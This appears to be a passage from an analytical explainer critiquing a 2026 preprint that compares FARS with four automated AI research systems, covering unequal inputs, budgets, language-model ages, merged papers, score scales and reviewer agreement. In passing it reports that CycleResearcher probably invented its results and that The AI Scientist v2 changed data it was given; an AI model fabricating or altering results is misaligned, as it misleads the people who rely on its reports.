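Data-to-Paper, the oldest of the four, comes from the Technion in Israel and has a narrower purpose. It tests hypotheses about an existing dataset and doesn't need to invent a new method or train a large model. Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024) applied it mostly to health data in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*.

The system works through 17 fixed steps. It explores the data, searches the literature, and chooses a research goal and hypothesis, unless the user supplies the goal. It then plans the tests, writes and runs the analysis code, turns the output into tables, and writes the paper. Ordinary software checks the result of each step, and in some steps a second language model comments on it. Producing a paper takes about an hour.

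Its most distinctive feature is that readers can trace the numbers. A number in the results section can link to a table, the table to an output file, and the file to the lines of code that produced it. The software checks these links, so the writing model can't easily include an invented number. The links also make mistakes in the analysis much easier to find, though they don't guarantee that it is right.

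Ifargan and colleagues tested whether their system's papers were correct, rather than how a reviewer would score them. In one test, the system chose its own questions about two datasets, a US health survey with 253,680 responses and a record of Twitter interactions between members of Congress. Eight of the ten papers it wrote were correct apart from minor wording problems, and two had fundamental mistakes. The developers checked the papers by hand, which is stronger evidence of accuracy than an automated review, but they were checking their own system.

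The system did less well on harder tasks. One was to repeat a published study that built several models to predict how deep a breathing tube should go in a child's windpipe. About 90 percent of the runs failed when the developers gave the system the study's full goal. When they asked for fewer models, the error rate fell to 10 to 20 percent. With two or three short comments from a person, the system succeeded at the full task.

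Ifargan and colleagues acknowledge that their system's ideas are not very novel, that it can't follow up on its own findings, and that it produces only text and tables. These limits matter because the comparison grades originality and significance, and a correct but routine analysis may deserve a low grade on both. The preprint's plans also came from FARS, which designs new machine learning experiments and doesn't start from a finished dataset.

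### How current were the four systems?

When FARS had its first public run, the paper on v2 was ten months old and the one on Data-to-Paper was almost two years old. Language models improved a great deal in that time. For their *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models produced higher-scoring papers. The models' release dates accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). The team's own automated reviewer assigned the scores, but the pattern suggests that an old system with a new language model could do much better than its original paper indicates.

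The AI Scientist had already benefited from this. The template-free system in the *Nature* paper, which uses v2's tree search, wrote its code with Claude Sonnet 4 and developed its ideas with OpenAI's o3, both newer than the models in v2's first paper. A fair comparison of FARS with its rivals therefore has to account for which language models they used, as well as how the systems work.

Newer systems also existed by the time of the preprint. *ARAC* (2026), a benchmark from the same month, cites AutoSOTA and AutoResearchClaw, and Google's ScientistTwo followed in September. By August 2026, the four systems that Ravideshik and Kejriwal call "leading" were leading mainly in their historical importance to the field.

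## How was the comparison run, and did the systems compete on equal terms?

Ravideshik and Kejriwal ran four systems and used existing papers from Analemma's public run of FARS as a reference, which they call "a quality standard produced by a mature automated research system". The four systems used an older language model than FARS and, as far as the reported costs show, had much smaller budgets. Most of the unequal conditions arose because FARS was not rerun for the comparison.

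### From proposals to papers

The 15 proposals cover topics in AI safety and machine learning, such as finding hidden triggers in a model, reducing bias with paraphrased training data, and defending against padding attacks.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal used only proposals for which FARS had released a code repository containing data, largely because Data-to-Paper needs a dataset. They don't report how many proposals met this condition or how they chose among them. The 15 they chose have numbers from FA0001 to FA0080, while FARS's numbering goes up to at least FA0328, so these proposals probably come from early in the run.

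For each rival, they then wrote a wrapper, software that converts a proposal into the form that system requires. The wrappers for CycleResearcher and both versions of The AI Scientist restructured the problem and its background, and prepared code where needed. The wrapper for Data-to-Paper took the dataset from FARS's repository instead of using the proposal.

CycleResearcher and Data-to-Paper each wrote one paper per proposal. The AI Scientist writes a separate paper for each research idea. Ravideshik and Kejriwal set both versions of it to three ideas per proposal, so each version produced 45 papers. A language model then read the source text of each set of three and combined their main contributions into one paper, which left each rival system with 15 papers.

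According to the preprint, every rival completed a paper for every proposal without human help. Other testers, including Beel and colleagues, had more failures. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave eight tasks to each of six systems, including CycleResearcher and both versions of The AI Scientist. Three of the 48 runs produced nothing, and eight more produced papers shorter than three pages. Ravideshik and Kejriwal don't mention how often they restarted failed runs, or whether a system could still write its paper after its experiments crashed.

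### How the models graded the papers

Each language model graded every paper on originality, rigor, clarity and significance, and also gave it an overall grade. The preprint doesn't explain how the overall grade relates to the other four. It also leaves out the reviewers' instructions, the number of times each model graded a paper, and whether the reviewers could see which system had written it. A system's name on the first page could influence a grade, and the published version of FA0328 lists FARS as its first author.

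The preprint gives no formula for the synthesis score either. In its results table, the score always equals the median of the three overall grades. A rounded average fits almost as well, but not for FARS's paper FA0035, which received grades of 2, 4 and 2. Those average 2.67, which would round to 3, yet the paper's synthesis score is 2.

If the synthesis score is the median of the scores from GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude, GPT-5.4 can't change it when the other two agree. Ravideshik and Kejriwal found a rank correlation of 0.961 between the synthesis score and Gemini's scores, and the same correlation for Claude's, and took this as support for their method. But if Gemini and Claude usually agree, they mostly determine the median, so their scores would correlate strongly with it anyway.

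The methods section also describes a different scoring system, which rates a paper's structure, citations, novelty and methods. It calls this the main system and the grading of originality, rigor, clarity and significance a supplement. The section includes a plan to test whether the two agree, but the results include only the supplementary grades. The missing scores could have shown whether FARS's lead depended on the criteria the reviewers were given.

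Ravideshik and Kejriwal also describe statistical tests between pairs of systems but don't report any. This omission matters less, because readers can do a simple test themselves. FARS had a higher synthesis score than v2 on all 15 proposals. If the two systems were equally likely to win each proposal, the probability that either one would win all 15 is 2 × (1/2)¹⁵, or about 0.00006. Luck is a poor explanation for FARS's lead, but this calculation can't rule out an unfair advantage that FARS had on every proposal.

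### Time and cost

Ravideshik and Kejriwal report these figures for the four rivals:

| System | Minutes per paper | Cost per paper | Possible papers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v1 | 72 | $16 | 20 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 88 | $26 | 16 |
| CycleResearcher | 10 | $17 | 144 |
| Data-to-Paper | 20 | $9 | 72 |

The benchmark paper leaves FARS out of its comparison of speed and cost because FARS's papers already existed, and it acknowledges that FARS's costs aren't directly comparable. It concludes from the other four systems that faster and cheaper systems write worse papers, but its own scores contradict this. It describes CycleResearcher, the fastest of the four, as the strongest, and Data-to-Paper, the cheapest, is the only one with an average synthesis score above the minimum of 1.

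It is also unclear whether the figures for The AI Scientist cover one idea or a whole merged paper. If they cover a merged paper, v2 spent only about 29 minutes and $9 on each idea.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal may have run CycleResearcher's procedure with GPT-4o instead of the specially trained model that was its main innovation. Their preprint lists GPT-4o as the language model for all four rivals and adds that CycleResearcher used GPUs for reinforcement learning, which means training a model by rewarding good output. But CycleResearcher's developers did that training before they released it, and the system doesn't need more to write a paper. When Gaddipati and colleagues ran CycleResearcher's own 12-billion-parameter model, a paper took about four minutes and cost $0.46, compared with 10 minutes and $17 in the preprint.

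### FARS had already carried out the proposals

The choice of proposals gave FARS an advantage because FARS had designed them to fit its own computing budget. The rivals work under different limits. According to Lu and colleagues, v1 stops an experiment after two hours, and v2 stops each attempt after one hour. An experiment that FARS could run overnight might have to be made much smaller before either of them could run it.

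FARS also had more information about each proposal, because its later agents could use the literature it had gathered while developing the idea. The converted proposal is the only input mentioned in the preprint for the rivals that received one.

The comparison also had a selection effect. Every proposal in it had already led to a finished FARS paper, so a proposal on which FARS had failed could not appear, while the other systems had to attempt every proposal they received.

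Giving the rivals FARS's proposals probably favored FARS overall, because a plan is of little use to a system that can't run the experiments in it. But it may have helped the rivals in one respect. Choosing a good question is a large part of research, and FARS had already done that for them. A rival that followed the plan could get credit for FARS's originality, which would narrow the gap between them. Sharing proposals also meant that the reviewers compared papers on roughly the same subjects.

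### The rivals received different inputs

A wrapper can unintentionally change a task. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a comparison in which v2 had access to the same datasets as the other systems but didn't use them, because it is designed to gather its own. Luo and colleagues had also seen v2 change the data it was given. v2 can therefore turn a proposal that depends on a particular dataset into a different study. Requiring v2 to produce three ideas from each FARS proposal adds to this risk, because each proposal is about a single hypothesis.

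The systems also received different forms of input. Gaddipati and colleagues compared the vocabulary of each generated paper with that of the human-written paper behind its task. Papers by v2, which received a title, keywords and an abstract, had an average similarity of 0.42. Papers by CycleResearcher, which received a topic and a list of references, averaged 0.25. They point out that this similarity is weak evidence of quality, but the scores suggest that systems with less information wrote papers that strayed further from the task. The preprint doesn't describe what the wrappers produced, or where the references for CycleResearcher came from.

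v1 also needed a template for each proposal, and Beel and colleagues had taken 15 hours to write one. Ravideshik and Kejriwal don't explain how they obtained theirs. If they adapted FARS's released code, v1 began with a working version of the experiment it had to run, which would be a large advantage. If the wrapper generated the templates, v1 may have started from code that barely worked.

Data-to-Paper had the most unusual task, because it received a dataset and had to find its own question. The preprint doesn't specify whether these datasets were inputs to FARS's experiments or results from them. On the web-agent proposal, the reviewers criticized Data-to-Paper for failing to connect its method to the evaluation problem, but Data-to-Paper had not received the proposal, which set out that problem.

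Ravideshik and Kejriwal had a practical reason for this, because Data-to-Paper can't work from a proposal. They also restricted the whole comparison to proposals with data so that Data-to-Paper could take part. Even so, its score doesn't measure how well it would carry out a FARS proposal. A separate comparison in which every system analyzed the same dataset would have been more informative.

### The merged papers

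The system writes three papers per proposal, and merging them was a way to get one. The alternatives also have drawbacks, since choosing the best paper requires someone to judge all three first, and choosing one at random could leave out the best.

But a merged paper is hard to write well. Three studies may use different data, baselines and measures, and a paper covering all three will probably explain each less fully. FARS's papers each concentrate on one hypothesis, so merging could easily lower a rival's grade for clarity. The merging model had only the text of the papers, without code or logs to resolve contradictions between results, and it could have introduced errors that neither v1 nor v2 had made. It might also have improved some papers by cutting the weakest material or rewriting clumsy prose. The preprint doesn't name the model, so readers can't judge how good it was.

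Ravideshik and Kejriwal could measure the effect by having the same reviewers grade the 90 original papers. At 15 to 30 minutes per paper, this would take 22 to 45 hours of machine time.

But merging probably doesn't explain most of FARS's lead, because CycleResearcher and Data-to-Paper wrote single papers and still scored almost as low as The AI Scientist.

### The rivals used a language model from 2024

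GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so it was more than two years old when the preprint appeared. Ravideshik and Kejriwal used the much newer GPT-5.4 to grade the papers. Tang and co-authors don't name FARS's language models, but its image model dates from November 2025, so its language models were probably much newer than GPT-4o too.

GPT-4o was not the best available choice for The AI Scientist either. The v2 that Lu and colleagues describe uses GPT-4o only for smaller jobs, such as checking figures, and not for writing code. The developers of v1 identified the papers written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their best, and Tang and co-authors used only those papers to represent v1 when they compared it with FARS. Analemma's own comparison was therefore more favorable to v1 than the preprint's.

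Newer models can make a large difference, as the *Nature* paper showed for The AI Scientist. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* gives more recent evidence. It describes a test in which three general-purpose coding agents received the same short guidelines and wrote 39 papers each. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer (SAR), an automated reviewer that rates papers from 0 to 10, gave these average scores:

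| System | Language model | Average SAR score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.45 |
| FARS | Not disclosed | 5.06 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 4.93 |
| Kimi Code | Kimi K2.5 | 4.24 |

The three agents' scores differed by up to 1.2 points, but the models may not account for all of that difference because each came with its own coding tool. One agent scored higher than FARS with far less specialized software around it. The agents' papers covered different topics from FARS's, and SAR didn't check their results against the code. But the test makes it plausible that a simple system with a 2026 model could match FARS's scores from an automated reviewer.

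There are two reasonable arguments for using GPT-4o: running all four rivals on a single model makes them easier to compare with each other, and the setup is close to what a user would get by downloading the software. Gaddipati and colleagues kept to default or recommended models where possible, running v1 on GPT-4o and v2 on a combination of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. These arguments support the comparison among the rivals, but they don't make the comparison with FARS fair.

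### FARS had a much larger budget

FARS cost about $1,120 per paper, between 43 and 124 times as much as its rivals. This ratio is approximate. Tang and co-authors divided the cost of the entire run, including GPU fees and any projects that never became papers, by the number of finished papers, and the preprint doesn't break down the rivals' costs. The real difference per paper could therefore be smaller, but it would still be large.

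Both versions of The AI Scientist also seem to have had unusually short runs. Lu and colleagues report that v2 typically needs several hours and can take 15, but it ran for 88 minutes in the preprint. Gaddipati and colleagues measured about eight hours for v1, which ran for 72 minutes in the preprint. The tasks were different, and some of the FARS proposals may have needed only quick experiments. But the preprint's settings may also have cut the search short, or many experiments may have failed early.

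A shorter search probably hurts v2. Lu and colleagues tested this directly by allowing the system 4, 8, 16 or 32 attempts in the later stages of its experiments. They produced six papers at each setting and had their automated reviewer grade every paper five times. Scores improved with more attempts, though the test covered only three research ideas and the developers used their own reviewer.

Other evidence suggests that a bigger budget doesn't always help. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* repeated some of Codex's projects with eight H100 GPUs instead of one weaker A6000. The average score from reviewers who could see the code fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concluded that Codex's weak point was designing experiments. In *MLReplicate*, human reviewers preferred CycleResearcher's papers, which cost $0.46 each, to the work of a system called AI Researcher, at $17.72, although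 they saw only one paper by AI Researcher.

Spending $1,120 per paper would not necessarily have brought the rivals up to FARS's level. Extra money helps a system only if the system can use it to run better experiments, as v2 seems able to do with its tree search. Tang and co-authors report no test of FARS on a smaller budget, so it might also write nearly as good a paper for $26.

For the price of one FARS paper, v2 could write 43 papers at the preprint's rate, and its user could keep the best. The preprint compares average papers, so it doesn't show which option would be better value. A buyer who needs one good paper and doesn't mind the price could reasonably ignore the difference in cost.

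### Can the result show that FARS has the better design?

The preprint provides evidence that FARS's 15 papers looked better to its reviewers than the 60 papers from rival systems. The lead was consistent across the proposals, and the result could help someone choose among these papers as they stand. It doesn't show that FARS's architecture (its arrangement of agents, stages and checks) is better, because the systems differed in many other ways.

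Even if the language model were the only other difference, the preprint's results would not be enough to separate its effect from that of the architecture. This table shows which combinations the preprint tested, assuming that FARS did use newer models:

| | With GPT-4o | With a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tested | Not tested |
| FARS | Not tested | Tested |

The two tested combinations differ in both system and model. Measuring the effect of the architecture would require comparing systems that use the same model, and measuring the effect of the model would require comparing the same system across models. The two effects might also depend on each other. For example, FARS's long sequence of plans and checks could be very useful with a capable model but fail with one that can't follow it.

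Architecture probably matters to some extent. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a newer system that runs coding agents in parallel and checks their work at each stage. Ha removed or changed parts of the system and found signs that its reliability depended on how it coordinated the agents as well as on the underlying models. Gaddipati and colleagues consider workflow more important than computing power, but they warn that their comparison is harder to interpret because the systems used different language models.

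Most of the unequal conditions favor FARS, and its newer model and larger budget could be important. The preprint therefore likely overstates the advantage of FARS's architecture, though it is unclear by how much. FARS could still outperform the other systems in a fair comparison.

### A more even comparison

A fairer comparison would use proposals that none of the competing systems had produced. Gaddipati and colleagues took theirs from eight award-winning papers from a 2025 machine learning conference. They reduced each paper to its hypotheses, experimental design, measures and main findings, then gave every system the same content in a format it could accept. Newer language models may have seen those papers during training, so unpublished proposals by researchers would now be better.

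*ScienceClaw* (2026) compared its team's own research agent with others and set useful rules for running the systems. The team ran each rival in its best released configuration. It finalized the software connecting the rivals to the test before seeing the test questions, so it couldn't adjust that software to favor any system. All the systems used GPT-5.4 to improve themselves and had the same number of rounds to do so.

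Under similar rules, FARS and both versions of The AI Scientist would use the same current language model. CycleResearcher would have to keep its own model, because its training is a central part of the system, and Data-to-Paper would compete only on tasks that start from a dataset. Each system would submit one unmerged paper per proposal, chosen by its own procedure, and a failed run would receive the lowest grade. The organizers would remove the systems' names and put all the papers in the same format.

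Testing the systems at two budgets would show how much of FARS's lead depends on money. Running three systems on 15 proposals would cost $50,400 at $1,120 per paper and $1,125 at $25 per paper. The total is less than a third of what Analemma spent on FARS's public run. The main obstacle is that FARS is closed-source, so Analemma would have to run it or let the organizers do so.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal could run a smaller test without Analemma's help. They could rerun v2 on the same 15 proposals with a current language model, v2's full search and no merging, then have the same reviewers grade the new papers alongside FARS's. At v2's limit of 15 hours per paper, the runs would total at most 225 hours, and several could run at once. If v2 still scored near the bottom, its older model and short runs would be much less convincing explanations for FARS's lead. If v2 came close to FARS, those two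 factors would probably account for most of the lead.

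## What were the scores, and do they mean "twice as good"?

FARS's 15 papers averaged between 2.1 and 2.5 out of 5, depending on the reviewer. Gemini and Claude gave almost every rival paper the lowest possible grade, while GPT-5.4 gave most of them a 2. Ravideshik and Kejriwal report these averages:

| System | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Claude | Synthesis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 2.14 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.27 |
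| CycleResearcher | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Data-to-Paper | 1.87 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 1.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

FARS scored more than twice as high as every rival with Gemini and Claude. This doesn't mean its papers were twice as good, because the ratio depends on the number the scale starts at. The grades support only the weaker claim that FARS's papers looked at least as good as the rivals' on every proposal, and usually better.

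The published averages contain two small mistakes. GPT-5.4 gave FARS three 3s and twelve 2s, which average 2.20, not the published 2.14. The calculation probably left out one of the 3s, since 30 ÷ 14 ≈ 2.14. The abstract also gives the rivals' averages as 1.00 to 1.87, although CycleResearcher averaged 2.0 in GPT-5.4's grades. With both corrections, FARS leads the best rival by 0.20 points in those grades, instead of the 0.27 implied by the abstract.

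### Originality, rigor, clarity and significance

FARS received combined reviewer scores of 2.87 for clarity and 2.00 each for originality, rigor and significance. Its rivals scored close to the minimum of 1. The highest rival score that Ravideshik and Kejriwal single out is CycleResearcher's 1.60 for clarity.

FARS doesn't score more than twice as high as the best rival on any of these four measures. No rival can score below 1, so a score of 2.00 is at most twice a rival's. On clarity, FARS's score is 2.87 ÷ 1.60 ≈ 1.8 times CycleResearcher's. "More than 2×" therefore applies only to the overall grades.

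FARS's best score was for clarity, which fits its focus on one hypothesis per paper. Merging may have lowered the clarity scores of both versions of The AI Scientist.

Reviewers can also judge clarity from the text alone more easily than any other quality, and a paper can be clear even if its research is unsound. CycleResearcher had the best clarity score among FARS's rivals even though it probably invented its results. Language models may also be lenient about clarity. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with the human reviewers of 898 conference papers and found that nearly all the models criticized clarity less often. The share of GPT-5.4's criticisms that concerned clarity was 15 percentage points lower than the human reviewers' share.

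### The web-agent paper

Ravideshik and Kejriwal examine one proposal (FA0006) in detail. It was to have a language model judge web agents twice, once with the agent's own reasoning and once without it. FARS's paper received a 3 from GPT-5.4, a 4 from Gemini and a 3 from Claude, for a synthesis score of 3. The four rivals each had a synthesis score of 1, and Ravideshik and Kejriwal call this a "three-fold advantage".

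The reviewers' comments give some idea of what the grades meant. FARS's paper described a procedure that a reader could follow: run the same judge on both versions of each attempt, then apply a stricter set of evidence-based rules to any disagreement. It also reported results on a sample of attempts. CycleResearcher's paper correctly identified the problem, that an agent's reasoning can mislead the judge, but didn't explain how to carry out or test the two-way comparison. The papers from The AI Scientist lacked experimental details and didn't specify the method clearly. Data-to-Paper's paper misdescribed existing tests of web agents, though the system had never received the proposal.

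These differences are substantial, and a human reader would probably also prefer a paper that explains its method. But the example is not typical, because FA0006 has the highest average grade of all 15 FARS papers, although Ravideshik and Kejriwal call it representative. Only four of the 15 had a synthesis score of 3, and the other eleven had a 2.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal also conclude from this case that reviewers agree more about FARS's papers than about its rivals'. The full set of grades only partly supports this. All three reviewers gave the same grade to eight of the 15 FARS papers, but to only about nine of the 60 rival papers. Most of the disagreement over the rival papers came from GPT-5.4 giving a 2 where the other two gave a 1. The largest disagreements were over FARS's papers. Gemini gave the one on uncertainty calibration a 4, while the other two reviewers each gave it a 2. Gemini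 gave the one on attention-based explanations a 1, while Claude gave it a 3. No rival paper's grades differed by two points.

### How the ratio depends on the scale

Numbering the preprint's five grades from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would subtract 1 from every average. The ratios between FARS and the best rival would change a great deal:

| Reviewer | FARS and best rival, scale 1–5 | Ratio | FARS and best rival, scale 0–4 | Ratio |
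|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.20 and 2.00 | 1.1 | 1.20 and 1.00 | 1.2 |
| Gemini | 2.47 and 1.07 | 2.3 | 1.47 and 0.07 | 22 |
| Claude | 2.47 and 1.00 | 2.5 | 1.47 and 0 | None |
| Synthesis score | 2.27 and 1.07 | 2.1 | 1.27 and 0.07 | 19 |

On the second scale, Claude's grades don't give a ratio because the divisor is zero. If the grades ran from 6 to 10 instead, the synthesis ratio would fall to 7.27 ÷ 6.07 ≈ 1.2. FARS could therefore appear 1.2, 2.1 or 19 times as good from identical reviews, depending on the scale.

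The ratio also depends on how the three reviewers' grades are combined. The synthesis score appears to be their median. Averaging the grades instead gives FARS 2.38 and CycleResearcher, the best rival by this measure, 1.33, a ratio of about 1.8.

The ratio between systems' scores also varies with the reviewer, even when all the reviewers rank the systems the same way. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), which used a different task, a person and three language models scored 73 claims by three research agents from 1 to 5. All four ranked the agents identically, but the top agent's average was 1.4 times the bottom agent's in the person's scores and 1.8 times in GPT-5's scores.

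Some ratios would be legitimate, such as those between the numbers of papers that reach a given grade, because a count has a true zero. All 15 FARS papers had a synthesis score of at least 2, compared with one paper by Data-to-Paper and none by the other rivals, so FARS had 15 times as many as the best rival. Four FARS papers scored at least 3, and no rival papers did. These comparisons describe the grades fairly, but they depend heavily on the minimum score chosen, and neither gives a ratio of two.

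### What about the gap in points?

FARS's synthesis score is 1.2 points above Data-to-Paper's whether the grades start at 0, 1 or 6. The ratio between the scores changes with the starting number, so the difference is a better summary. Using the difference still assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is equal to the step from 2 to 3.

It is harder to know whether 1.2 points is a lot, because reviewers differ in how far apart they score good and bad papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* compared human reviewers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer on 200 submissions to the conference ICLR, half of which the conference had accepted. The human scores for accepted and rejected papers were 1.52 points apart on average, and the automated reviewer's were only 0.25 apart. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), the gap was 1.53 points for human reviewers and 0.87 for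 GPT-5, while a Llama model and a Qwen model hardly separated accepted from rejected papers.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal didn't include any human-written papers, so readers can't tell from the grades whether FARS is slightly better than poor systems or close to professional work. If GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude had graded some accepted and rejected conference papers along with the 75 papers, readers could compare FARS's lead with the difference between those two groups' grades.

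FARS's scores make the second possibility look unlikely, at least in these reviewers' opinion. Its average of 2.27 is less than a third of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top. The highest score was a 4, which Gemini gave to two of its papers, and the other reviewers never went above 3. The grades seem to show that FARS's papers were weak, though less weak than its rivals', while a buyer who heard only that FARS scored twice as high might expect good papers.

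### The rivals are all at the bottom of the scale

Of the 60 rival papers, 59 had a synthesis score of 1. Claude gave a 1 to all 60, and Gemini gave a 1 to all but one. This is a floor effect, where scores pile up at the lowest mark and hide any differences between papers below it.

As a result, the synthesis scores can't be used to rank the rivals. Data-to-Paper leads slightly because a single paper, on the stability of robot control policies, received a 2. GPT-5.4's grades vary a little more and put CycleResearcher first and v2 last, but the gap between them amounts to only five of 15 papers getting a 1 instead of a 2.

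A paper with real but badly explained results and a paper with invented results could also both deserve the lowest grade, though the first is more useful to a reader. Gemini and Claude gave CycleResearcher, which doesn't run experiments, the same grade as The AI Scientist every time.

The scale's floor could also hide improvement. With a newer language model and a full-length search, v2 might have written much better papers and still received a 1. So an unchanged score in a rerun would be weak evidence that the model and search length don't matter, unless the reviewers used a scale that distinguished more finely between weak papers.

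We can't tell from the scores whether the floor understates or overstates FARS's lead. If lower grades had been available, the reviewers might have put some rivals far below their present position, which would widen the gap. Or they might have put a few of the better rival papers just below FARS's weakest, and the gap would then look small for those papers. The ratio came out near two because, when the rivals average 1, it equals FARS's own average, so any system that averages above 2 is "more than 2×" better.

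### How well did the reviewers agree?

Ravideshik and Kejriwal's main evidence that the grades are reliable is the rank correlation of 0.907 between Gemini's and Claude's grades across all 75 papers, which they write shows "genuine quality signals rather than arbitrary noise". The published grades reproduce this figure, but much of the correlation comes from the 59 papers that both reviewers gave a 1.

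Suppose a reviewer saw only the name of the system and gave every FARS paper a 2 and every other paper a 1. Its scores would have a rank correlation of 0.99 with Claude's published grades and 0.92 with Gemini's. Both are higher than the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's grades, even though this reviewer would know nothing about the quality of any individual paper.

A stricter test is whether Gemini and Claude agree about which of FARS's own papers are better. The preprint doesn't report this, but readers can work it out from the grades of the 15 papers:

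| Gemini's grade | Papers that Claude graded 2 | Papers that Claude graded 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Claude's and Gemini's grades agree only slightly. If they agreed closely, most papers in the top rows would be in the middle column and most in the bottom rows would be on the right. Gemini's lowest-graded paper was among Claude's highest, and one of Gemini's two highest-graded papers received only a 2 from Claude.

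With tied papers sharing their average rank, Gemini's ranks are 1 for the paper graded 1, 5.5 for the eight graded 2, 11.5 for the four graded 3 and 14.5 for the two graded 4. Claude's are 4.5 for the eight papers graded 2 and 12 for the seven graded 3. The average rank is 8 for both. Multiplying each paper's two distances from 8 and adding up the products gives 37.5. The squared distances add up to 232.5 for Gemini and 210 for Claude, so

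ρ = 37.5 ÷ √(232.5 × 210) ≈ 0.17.

This recalculated figure is far below 0.907, which suggests that Gemini and Claude agreed strongly that FARS's papers were better than the others but agreed only weakly, if at all, on which FARS papers were best.

The low correlation doesn't prove that they can't tell good papers from bad. With only 15 papers, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. Correlations also usually fall when all the papers are of similar quality, because small differences are harder to judge. Grades of 2 and 3 are also too coarse to express such differences well. Experienced human reviewers might not do much better on the same papers.

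But it does weaken the argument that the reviewers validated each other. Gemini and Claude shared one broad distinction, between FARS and everything else. They may have made it because FARS's research was better, or because of something else its papers share, such as their layout, their length or, if the reviewers saw it, the system's name on the first page. A high correlation can't separate these explanations.

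The two reviewers' averages for FARS are also identical at 2.47, but that doesn't show that they graded its papers the same way. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) warns that close averages, close scores for each paper and a similar ranking are separate claims. In its experiments with four language models, one set of instructions included past papers for reference and told the models to score lower. These instructions brought the average closest to that of human reviewers but produced a lower rank correlation with them.

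### Was GPT-5.4 wrong, or only different?

GPT-5.4's published correlations are 0.318 with Gemini and 0.315 with Claude. These figures seem to be affected by the missing grade described earlier. Leaving out GPT-5.4's grade for either FARS paper FA0007 or FA0042 reproduces both figures and its published correlation of 0.325 with the synthesis score. With all 75 grades, the correlations with Gemini and Claude are both about 0.37. This calculation assumes that GPT-5.4 gave each CycleResearcher paper a 2, as the average of 2.0 suggests.

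A correlation of 0.37 is still weak. Ravideshik and Kejriwal infer that GPT-5.4 uses "substantially different criteria" from the other two. The individual grades suggest, more specifically, that the models differ in the grade they normally give. GPT-5.4 gave a 2 to 63 of the 75 papers, including 12 by FARS, and used the other grades only for papers that stood out. Gemini and Claude normally gave rival papers a 1. The resulting patterns of ties are very different, which lowers the rank correlation even if the reviewers identify the same strengths and weaknesses.

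GPT-5.4's exceptions all favored FARS. All three of its 3s went to FARS papers, and all nine of its 1s went to rivals' papers, five of them to v2's. The three FARS papers also received at least a 3 from both Gemini and Claude.

Within the 15 FARS papers, GPT-5.4 appears to be the reviewer that agrees best with the others. In the same recalculation, its grades have a correlation of 0.57 with Gemini's and 0.53 with Claude's, while the correlation between Gemini's and Claude's grades is 0.17. GPT-5.4's two correlations depend on only three papers with a grade of 3, so the difference could easily be chance. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-5.4 is just an unreliable reviewer that the other two should overrule.

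Other comparisons don't show that Gemini's and Claude's ratings generally agree either. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared reviews of the same conference papers by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google's Gemini gave significantly higher ratings than the other two models to rejected papers and to both groups of accepted papers. For rejected papers, the ratings by the OpenAI model and Claude did not differ significantly from each other or from those of human reviewers.

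In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, the strictest of the three models was also the closest to human judgment. GPT-5 gave 56 percent of the claims exactly the same score as a human judge did, compared with 58 percent for a second human judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched on 27 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 19 percent, and both tended to score higher. That task involved single claims instead of whole papers, and the models were older than those in the preprint. The result shows that two models can both be further from human judgment than a third, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 was right about FARS.

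There is also evidence that GPT-5.4 was instead too generous to the rivals. Li and colleagues found that language models tend to overrate weak submissions. If many of the 60 rival papers were as bad as the comments suggest the web-agent proposal was, they may have deserved the lowest grade. But GPT-5.4 is not usually lenient. On a 10-point scale, it rated two sets of ICLR papers 0.45 and 0.54 points lower than human reviewers did, while most of the other models gave higher ratings than people.

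A different standard is therefore a better explanation than plain error, but the preprint can't show whose standard was more appropriate. Human experts would need to grade some of the same rival papers to settle that. There is a clear gap between FARS and the rest under Gemini's and Claude's standard, but under GPT-5.4's, most papers by every system, including FARS, belong in the same category.

### FARS and its rivals on each proposal

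The order of the grades doesn't depend on how the scale is numbered, so it gives the safest comparison. For each proposal, FARS either had a higher grade than all four rivals, tied with the best of them or fell behind:

| Reviewer | FARS ahead of every rival | FARS level with the best rival | FARS behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude | 15 | 0 | 0 |

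None of the three reviewers rated a rival's paper above FARS's on any proposal. Gemini had two ties: FARS and Data-to-Paper both received a 2 on the robot control proposal, and all five systems received a 1 on the attention-based explanations proposal.

The same comparison can be made between papers on different proposals. If you picked one of the 15 FARS papers and one of the 60 rival papers at random, Claude would always have given the FARS paper a higher grade. Gemini would have done so about 92 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 32 percent of the time. In the other 68 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 would have given both papers the same grade.

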